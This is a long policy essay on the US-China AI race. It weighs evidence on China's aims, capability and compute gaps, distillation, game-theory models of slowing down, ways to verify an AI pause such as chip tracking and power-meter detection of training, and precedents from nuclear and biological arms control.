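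Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples of technology companies and investors citing competition with China to seek government money or oppose regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that OpenAI should get billions from the government because China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said a Californian bill requiring safety tests of powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". According to *Against racing to AGI*, OpenAI has also argued that copyright rules could damage America's prospects in the race. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data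 center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that by May 2026 a group backed by tech figures was paying influencers to portray China as a technological threat.

Anthropic and Nvidia have opposite interests, but both present their preferred policy as the way for America to win the AI race. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, wants America to share its technology with the world. If the race can justify both policies, it is little help to a government choosing between them.

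The story may still be true, because a company can profit from a true warning. The critics also have backers. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. But the same foundation also funded research groups that appear to have shaped President Biden's policy of holding China back.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win an AI race, leaving aside whether the race is real. It would help only if a lead lasted, regulation slowed innovation a lot, and the extra speed made the country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, arguing that AI capabilities spread within months and that clear rules can attract investment. Abiri credits environmental standards, for example, with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Deregulation, Abiri adds,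 would make it easier for adversaries and terrorists to get tools for propaganda and biological weapons.

The point about regulation is little help to supporters of a pause, because a well-designed safety rule might not slow development, whereas a pause is meant to. The point about short leads helps them more, since a country gives up less by slowing down if its lead wouldn't have lasted anyway. But short leads also mean that if one country holds back, a rival's model will have the same dangerous abilities only a few months later.

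### What China's planners and companies want

Chan (2026) told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI". They want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and China's AI industry is concentrating on cheaper models, wider adoption, and physical uses such as robots. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the government's "AI Plus" plan. The government also hasn't tried to pool the country's compute, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require.

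China's latest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious, while Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats the plan as a sign that China may be moving towards a real push for AGI. A single phrase is weak evidence for either reading, and the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is less dramatic than the English term.

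Chinese companies' aims are much less ambiguous. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a news report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). But these companies have far less money than their American competitors. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while OpenAI has received $13 billion from Microsoft.

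People who deny that China is racing often compare the Chinese government with American companies. This is a bit unfair, because the American government has no AGI programme either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks has said that winning means the world runs on American technology, which is close to Beijing's interest in adoption. Companies in both countries say they want AGI, and both governments work hard to get their country's AI widely used. The clearest difference is in how much money and compute the companies have.

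China does have one crash programme, for chips, which Chan describes as "Manhattan Project-like". The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls. Chinese chips made up 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, after years in which Nvidia had held 90 percent or more. A $138 billion state venture fund also has robotics as a key target. A country that made its own advanced chips would be better placed to pursue AGI later, whatever it wants the chips for now. But Chan says American restrictions accelerated the chip programme, so it is poor evidence that China started the race.

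China's armed forces want AI too, but they can buy drone navigation, target recognition and hacking tools even if no one in Beijing is aiming for superintelligence. Such purchases are good evidence of ordinary military competition, in which each side tries not to fall behind. An enormous military training cluster would be better evidence that China is racing for a decisive advantage, and it would be hard to hide from satellites. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign in 2025 of a Manhattan Project-style effort to build AGI.

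China's aims may also matter less than this argument suggests. A company that only wants to sell better coding agents will build much of what a company pursuing AGI would build, and Chinese developers are working hard on coding and on long tasks that AI carries out by itself.

China's aims can also change. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

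### How far behind Chinese models are

Trump says the United States is ahead of China "by a lot", which doesn't quantify the lead. Researchers usually measure the gap as the number of months since a leading model first matched the follower's current score. The result depends heavily on which models and test they choose.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, compared downloadable open-weight models with the best publicly available closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists its own similar comparisons of general ability and cyber skills in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results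 on public tests with results on private ones, whose data developers can't see. Another Epoch AI analysis compares countries instead of open and closed models.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight and public closed models, general ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
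| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Leading open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

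These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Public tests probably overstate the abilities of trailing models, because developers can prepare their models for them. Cyber skills are closer to what armed forces care about, and on Epoch AI's figures the gap in those skills is about twice the gap Raschka found in general ability. The cyber gap may be narrowing, since AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. All of the estimates are also likely to miss models that companies have not released. Anthropic had Mythos before the public could use anything like it, so the gap between the companies may be wider than the gap between their products.

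Another measure makes China look almost level with the United States. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "collapsed to 2.7%", citing Stanford University's AI Index. That figure comes from Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers from anonymous models. Arena uses these choices to give the models ratings like those of chess players. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, and the 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of 1,464.

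The percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under the Elo formula used in chess, a 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. People might also find two models equally good at writing a letter when only one can break into a secure network. Abiri's statement that the gap fell from nine to two percent in 13 months relies on an earlier edition of the same index and has the same weakness.

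The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in ability. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The researchers measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the site could use, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate the number of chips, and arrived at the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s.

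Comparing two sites exaggerates the difference between the countries. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. China's total is very uncertain because some of its chips are smuggled and its companies rent others abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents but expresses confidence only in the order of magnitude.

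American companies that slowed down for a year would keep their data centres. They could resume with several times the compute of their Chinese competitors, which would give them a good chance of regaining lost ground. China probably can't fix its compute shortage quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

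In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that China's electricity supply and research talent, which people worried about China often cite, would let it pull ahead during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful compute. It has many talented researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian also asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Better measurements of the American lead won't settle the argument if no lead is large enough.

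### What distillation explains

Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, may be one reason Chinese companies stay so close to American ones with so much less compute. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper ones, so the dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). In September it also accused Moonshot of passing nearly 300,000 requests from its users to Claude and presenting the answers as its own. China accused Washington of a "double standard", NDTV reported. But Beijing may have its own reasons to stop some of this traffic, because Chinese services that relay questions to Claude also send data abroad.

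Even if the accusations are true, distillation has limits. In one experiment, researchers used DeepSeek's R1 to train a model about a fifth of its size. The smaller model scored 92.8 percent on a maths test, close to R1's 97.3 percent, but only 49.1 percent on a hard science test where R1 scored 71.5 percent. Epoch AI concludes that distillation might let a company match broad frontier abilities with several times less compute, but doubts that it could make up for a tenfold shortage.

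*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about 6.5 months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of months, halving the lead is equivalent to cutting the compute advantage from 16-fold to fourfold. Distillation would then have the same effect as a roughly fourfold increase in China's training compute, which is consistent with Epoch AI's "several-fold" estimate.

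The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck. Chan says distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress, and that other likely reasons include more efficient models, smuggled chips and rented foreign compute. Some of what the institute attributes to distillation could be due to these other factors. Anthropic claims that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower end is close to the institute's 13 months, but reaching the upper end would require much more to go right.

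Some copying would continue under any ban. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the method largely secret. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors had already learned the most important thing from o1's release, which was that the approach worked. Security measures can't hide that from a rival that sees the finished product.

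### What a slowdown would cost

How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends on how much of China's progress comes from following America's. The numbers below illustrate this and are not a forecast.

Suppose the leader is L months ahead. It slows to a fraction r of its normal pace for T months, while the follower advances at a pace v, where 1 is the leader's normal pace. The gap at the end is:

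L + (r − v)T

If the leader starts 6 months ahead and works at half pace for 12 months while the follower continues at full pace, its lead shrinks to 6 + (0.5 − 1) × 12 = 0 months.

Now suppose half of the follower's progress depends on the leader's. That half also slows to half pace, so the follower's overall pace is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. The leader's remaining lead is 6 + (0.5 − 0.75) × 12 = 3 months.

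The table repeats the sum for leads of different sizes, again with 12 months at half pace.

| Follower's progress that depends on the leader | Follower's pace (v) | Starting 3 months ahead | Starting 6 months ahead | Starting 13 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 months behind | Level | 7 months ahead |
| Half | 0.75 | Level | 3 months ahead | 10 months ahead |
| All | 0.5 | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 13 months ahead |

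The same slowdown looks reckless on Raschka's estimate of the gap and acceptable on Epoch AI's estimate for cyber skills. A complete six-month pause, like the one the 2023 letter asked for, would delay development by six months, as would a year at half pace.

Blocking distillation would widen America's lead but make China's pace depend less on America's. The table also helps weigh these two effects. If blocking widened the lead from 6 months to 13 and ended China's dependence completely, America would be 7 months ahead after the slowdown instead of 3, so blocking would still be worthwhile.

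The formula leaves out several things that could change the result. A follower that is 6 months behind still has 6 months of the leader's earlier work to copy, so it might not slow down until well into the year. The leader would then lose more of its lead. But a follower that catches up has nothing left to copy and must rely on its own discoveries, so overtaking is harder than catching up. The formula also gives every month of lead the same value, which would be wrong if AI models began to speed up AI research dramatically.

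### From a better model to a stronger army

Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a technology policy group, told a congressional hearing that AI would transform "every battlefield", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins". But a country's lead in AI models doesn't help its army until soldiers can use them.

Putting military AI into service can take a long time. The Maven Smart System became a formal program of record almost nine years after Project Maven began, although troops were using versions of it well before then. Autonomous artillery needs factories, field tests and trained crews, and the US Army hopes to have it by fiscal 2028. Software for cyber operations takes much less time. The National Security Agency reportedly began deploying Mythos within months of Anthropic disclosing it.

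The lead that matters in a war is therefore a country's lead in models, plus the time its rival's forces take to adopt them, minus the time its own forces take. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that America is 6 months ahead in models, but its armed forces need 24 months to start using a new one and China's need 18. Both militaries would get equivalent tools at the same time. A slowdown that cut America's lead in models by 3 months would then put it 3 months behind in the field, but the Pentagon could make up the difference by adopting models 3 months faster.

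China publishes too little about its military programmes for outsiders to make the same estimate for China. American officials know their own agencies are slow to adopt AI, which is why Trump's June memorandum told agencies to rework their purchasing. As long as agency staff have worse AI than the public can buy, faster purchasing could give American forces better AI even if AI companies slowed development.

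A few months' lead matters more in some kinds of fighting than in others. A drone has to run its software on a small onboard computer, and the number of drones a country can build may matter more than which country has the best general-purpose model. A slowdown would probably hurt most in cyber operations. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An American lead gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before rivals have equally good tools, though it doesn't prevent attacks like these, because a model can be months behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Losing 3 months of a 6- or 7-month lead would be a real military setback.

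A lead of this size is still far from a decisive advantage. Arbel and Tokson argue that the military AI race has no finish line, because each new ability spreads to rivals who can build on it. They accept that the United States kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, but that lead depended on factories and manufacturing skill, which are harder to copy than software. They also doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear forces, since many of their systems are not networked. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise expects Chinese developers to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence.

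The main exception is an AI that improves itself so quickly that followers can't keep up. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would give a lasting lead, because returns to research usually diminish and progress would still depend on chips and electricity. Ó hÉigeartaigh, however, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, calls it "plausible" that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. If he is right, a lead of a few months could matter far more just before that point than it does today, and a government would need to know how close that point was to judge what it would lose by pausing.

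## Whether an agreement to slow down could hold

A country that slows its AI development loses much less if its rival slows down too. But each country might do better still by signing an agreement and secretly breaking it. Whether that temptation would wreck an agreement depends mainly on how dangerous the governments think racing is, and on how soon each could catch the other cheating.

### When slowing down pays

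Suppose the United States and China must each choose between slowing down and racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the view they oppose with the payoffs below, where higher numbers are better.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 3 each | US 0, China 4 |
| **United States races** | US 4, China 0 | 2 each |

If China slows, the United States gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and China faces the same choice. Both countries therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described among AI companies.

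Now suppose racing carries a chance q of a disaster worth 0 to everyone, such as losing control of a superintelligence. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − q) on average, and racing together is worth 2(1 − q). Slowing together is still worth 3. If China slows, the United States does better by slowing too whenever q is above 1/4, because 3 is then more than 4(1 − q).

Above that point the game is a stag hunt, another name for the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. Each country does best by matching its rival, so mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable outcomes.

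The choice depends on p, the chance that the rival will slow. At q = 1/2, slowing is worth 3p on average. Racing is worth 2 if the rival slows and 1 if it races, or 1 + p on average. Slowing is the better choice if 3p is more than 1 + p, which means the rival must be more than 50 percent likely to slow. That threshold would rise to about 88 percent if q were 30 percent and fall to 20 percent if q were 75 percent.

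None of this requires the two governments to like each other. Goodwill also helps less than one might expect. If q is 1/2 and the United States values China's gains half as much as its own, which would be remarkably generous towards a rival, it would still race if it were sure China would.

For an agreement to hold, both governments have to believe that racing is dangerous. If one puts q at 1/2 and the other puts it near zero, the second will race, and the first, expecting this, will race too. Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and he said after the September summit that America is "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. For a president who believes that, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and his best move is to race even if China sincerely promises to slow down.

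Fast detection could remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose AI poses no danger, the agreement lasts a year, and a country that discovers cheating starts racing at once. A cheating country gets 4 until it is caught and 2 once both countries are racing. If it escapes notice for a fraction f of the year, it averages 2 + 2f. That is less than the 3 it would get by complying when f is below one half. Inspectors who could find a secret project within six months would therefore make cheating unprofitable even for a government that saw no risk in AI. This reasoning fails if a lead of less than six months is decisive, which is why Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty fanciful.

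### Changing the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in three steps:

1. They cut the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1, because a race raises the risk of catastrophe and leaves less time for safety research.
2. They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring a decisive advantage. A rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project.
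3. They raise the payoff for slowing together from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate can reduce the dangers and are less likely to end up at war.

The third step matters most. After the first two, slowing and racing are equally good against a rival that slows, but racing is still better against one that races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would race. With the final numbers, it should slow if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will slow too. The argument against racing therefore depends heavily on cooperation being possible and working well. The paper makes only a broad case for this, citing the Cold War and verification methods that researchers are still developing.

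It also points out that a country's choice affects its rival's, which a single round of the game leaves out. Treating China's behaviour as fixed therefore makes racing look better than it is.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race. Even then, holding back may be better than racing. Suppose life under the rival's dominance is worth 1 and disaster is worth 0. If only the rival races, the chance of disaster is 30 percent, so holding back is worth 0.7. If both race, they cut more corners and the chance rises to 70 percent. Racing is then worth 0.6 if the outcome without disaster is worth 2 on average. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who says "China will race anyway" still has to estimate how much a second racer raises the risk of disaster.

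### A model of cutting corners

In practice, developers decide how much safety to give up, a choice that the payoff table simplifies to a country either racing or slowing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision for several teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

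Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so it loses ε/n. These balance at

s = μ/(en)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The risk rises with more teams and more enmity. It falls when μ is large, because skill then decides the race and skimping on safety gains little.

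Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if teams know only their own capability, or everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 1, so skipping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
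| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the race in the model is more dangerous when everyone's capability is public. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead has a safety level of only 0.2, and so an 80 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity would double the safety level to 0.4. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a narrow lead is dangerous, but it also means that a government can make a lead safer by reducing hostility as well as by lengthening the lead.

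There are exceptions to both patterns. At low enmity, full public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, as in the table. More teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take chances, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

The result about knowledge is a problem for Sarah Kreps and others who hope that openness will calm a race. It is less of a problem for an agreement, because inspectors can check whether a country is keeping its promise without revealing how good its AI models are. The teams in the race model also can't make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could take them away from this race to the bottom. The percentages depend on the assumptions that one team wins everything and that each increase in safety reduces speed by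 the same amount, so they aren't forecasts.

### What inspectors could see

Inspectors would have two jobs. They would have to check that known data centres were doing what their owners declared, and that nobody had hidden ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to do this for projects that use thousands of chips for months:

- security features built into the chips, which could keep a record of what each chip did
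- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- outside sensors, such as power meters
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

The three methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. According to Baker and colleagues, operators could probably get around the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

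How easily a hidden data centre can be found depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure size in H100s, a unit named after the Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. In a test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

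How useful this is depends on the limit inspectors have to enforce. In the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the cap on a single training run ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach a cap in about ten months if each carried out 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate for training.

| Cap on one training run | H100s needed | How easily outsiders could find the site |
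|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 100 | Almost impossible from outside |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1,000 | Hard, because it resembles an ordinary commercial building |
| 10²⁶ operations | 10,000 | Usually possible by satellite if nobody disguises it |
| 10²⁷ operations | 100,000 | Difficult to hide, though not impossible |

The strictest cap, from researchers at MIRI, is the hardest to enforce by looking for buildings, because a cheat could break it by running, over a long period, hardware that fits in a shipping container.

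A government that deliberately disguised a site could hide more. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, the upper end of which is larger than Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Such a site would be small beside Colossus 2 and would matter little while American companies were racing, but during a pause even a slow secret project could overtake the most advanced public projects.

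*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves because rogue data centres are so hard to find. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and the memory and machines they require, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for. China would also have to let inspectors into the factories that make its own chips.

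### Reading a power meter

If inspectors know about a data centre, a power meter could help them tell whether its operator is secretly training a model. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Answering users' questions doesn't produce this rhythm.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It caught at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator wasn't trying to hide them, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. They then tested eight ways of hiding a run. The best one, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, escaped detection over a full day in about 13 percent of runs. But it made learning less efficient, and in small tests the operator needed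 roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result.

This result is encouraging because a meter on the incoming cable doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. But Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, and other equipment whose power draw has a similar rhythm could set off the detector. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same researchers found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computing a site could do, though inspectors could tighten that limit a lot by re-running the declared work.

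### Research that needs only a few chips

Better algorithms let developers build equally capable AI with less compute, so a pause that limits only chips becomes weaker every year. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run people could build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement could keep lowering its compute cap to compensate, but the cap would then approach amounts of compute too small for inspectors to detect.

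The alternative is to restrict research as well, which is much harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster that small.

Secret researchers would still struggle to test their ideas unnoticed, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and testing them properly takes enough compute to attract attention. Probably only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so investigators would know roughly whom to watch. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut this research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. AI that does research by itself would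 make these estimates less reliable, because investigators could no longer count on interviewing researchers' colleagues or noticing who has stopped publishing.

Scher lists 28 methods for checking compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers. The American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and a similar scheme for AI could offer asylum to a researcher's family. Some other methods, such as monitoring researchers' work computers and sending undercover agents to recruit researchers, would be very intrusive, and a government might refuse them even if it accepted foreign inspectors at its data centres.

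### Chip tracking in late 2026

The verification tool closest to wide use checks where a chip is. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

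In March 2026, the American semiconductor industry's trade association called the chip-tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. But on November 30 it announced that some AI data centres outside the United States must use its tracking tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the chips Epoch AI counted worldwide.

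Eastland reported on December 4, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had since agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. The Act isn't law yet. It would let the government find out where chips are but not what they are doing, and it wouldn't let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require an advanced chip to check that it had a valid licence before it could operate.

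The US government wants chip-tracking tools to keep chips away from China, which makes them a poor starting point for a joint agreement. The Chinese government has little reason to trust a tracking system built by an American company to enforce American export controls. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring devices that both sides would examine before installing them. The devices would also have to protect the models and data they checked, or each government would suspect the other of using inspections to steal secrets.

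### Why autonomy is harder to check

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months in a building that uses as much electricity as thousands of homes, but the software that lets a drone choose its own target can run on a computer small enough to hold in one hand. Even if inspectors could examine that computer, they would learn only what was on it that day, and a soldier could install an update the next morning that removed the need for an operator's approval.

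If an agreement allowed only drones that wait for human approval before attacking, the permitted and forbidden versions might look and fly exactly alike. A drone that waits needs a camera, a radio and software that recognises vehicles, and one that doesn't wait can use the same parts. The agreement could ban the software altogether, but that would also ban drones that only help an operator to aim, which few armies would accept.

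Inspectors would also have far more weapons to check than data centres. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, while armies now buy small drones by the million. An AI company that opens its code to inspectors mainly risks its trade secrets, but an army that did so could show an enemy how to jam or deceive its weapons.

The November understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI would also be hard to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The evidence would be inside command posts, where foreign inspectors are unlikely to be present during a war.

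Governments could still make some limited checks, such as monitoring weapons tests and exports and counting large unmanned ships and aircraft. After a suspicious strike, investigators could ask for a tamper-proof record showing who had approved the target. A government might fake the record or refuse to provide it, but other countries would learn something from a refusal.

### Nuclear test bans

The closest precedent for a pause went badly. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspections. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing. It began a long series of tests the next day and set off the largest bomb in history that October. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed until the following April to restart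 its main programme of atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union had been able to prepare during the pause because other countries could see that it wasn't testing but couldn't see what it was preparing.

A company that stopped training during an AI pause could still collect data, design its next model and install more chips, then make a large jump in capability when it resumed. An agreement would need rules on those preparations, or at least on the number of chips each country could stockpile.

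The 1963 test ban treaty lasted much longer. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because American and Soviet negotiators couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. Concern about radioactive fallout also gave both governments a reason to sign that didn't depend on trust.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty held partly because it restricted the United States and the Soviet Union so little. Both countries moved their tests underground and kept improving their warheads, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China didn't sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. A cap on very large AI training runs might succeed in the same limited way. Inspectors could enforce it, but developers would shift their effort to better algorithms and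 smaller runs.

Good verification doesn't guarantee an agreement either. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear test explosions. Its sensor network detected every test that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was very small. But the treaty has never taken effect, because the United States, China and several other countries that must ratify it haven't done so.

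### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded the programme it had promised to give up. It hid much of the work in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

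The treaty had no inspections, and the same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons. Some Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were secretly cheating, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. In stag hunt terms, these officials saw almost no chance that their rival had slowed, and the treaty provided no way to correct that belief.

Secret AI research is more like this case than like nuclear testing, because the work can be done on a small scale, has legitimate uses and leaves few traces. Pasechnik's defection supports the idea of rewarding whistleblowers, but taking 14 years to expose a violation would be far too slow for an AI agreement.

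Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would expose defence and business secrets. AI companies and armed forces could raise the same objections to inspections of data centres.

### Blinding lasers

In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, under the convention that now hosts the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The ban has no inspections, yet no country is known to have since adopted these weapons on a large scale.

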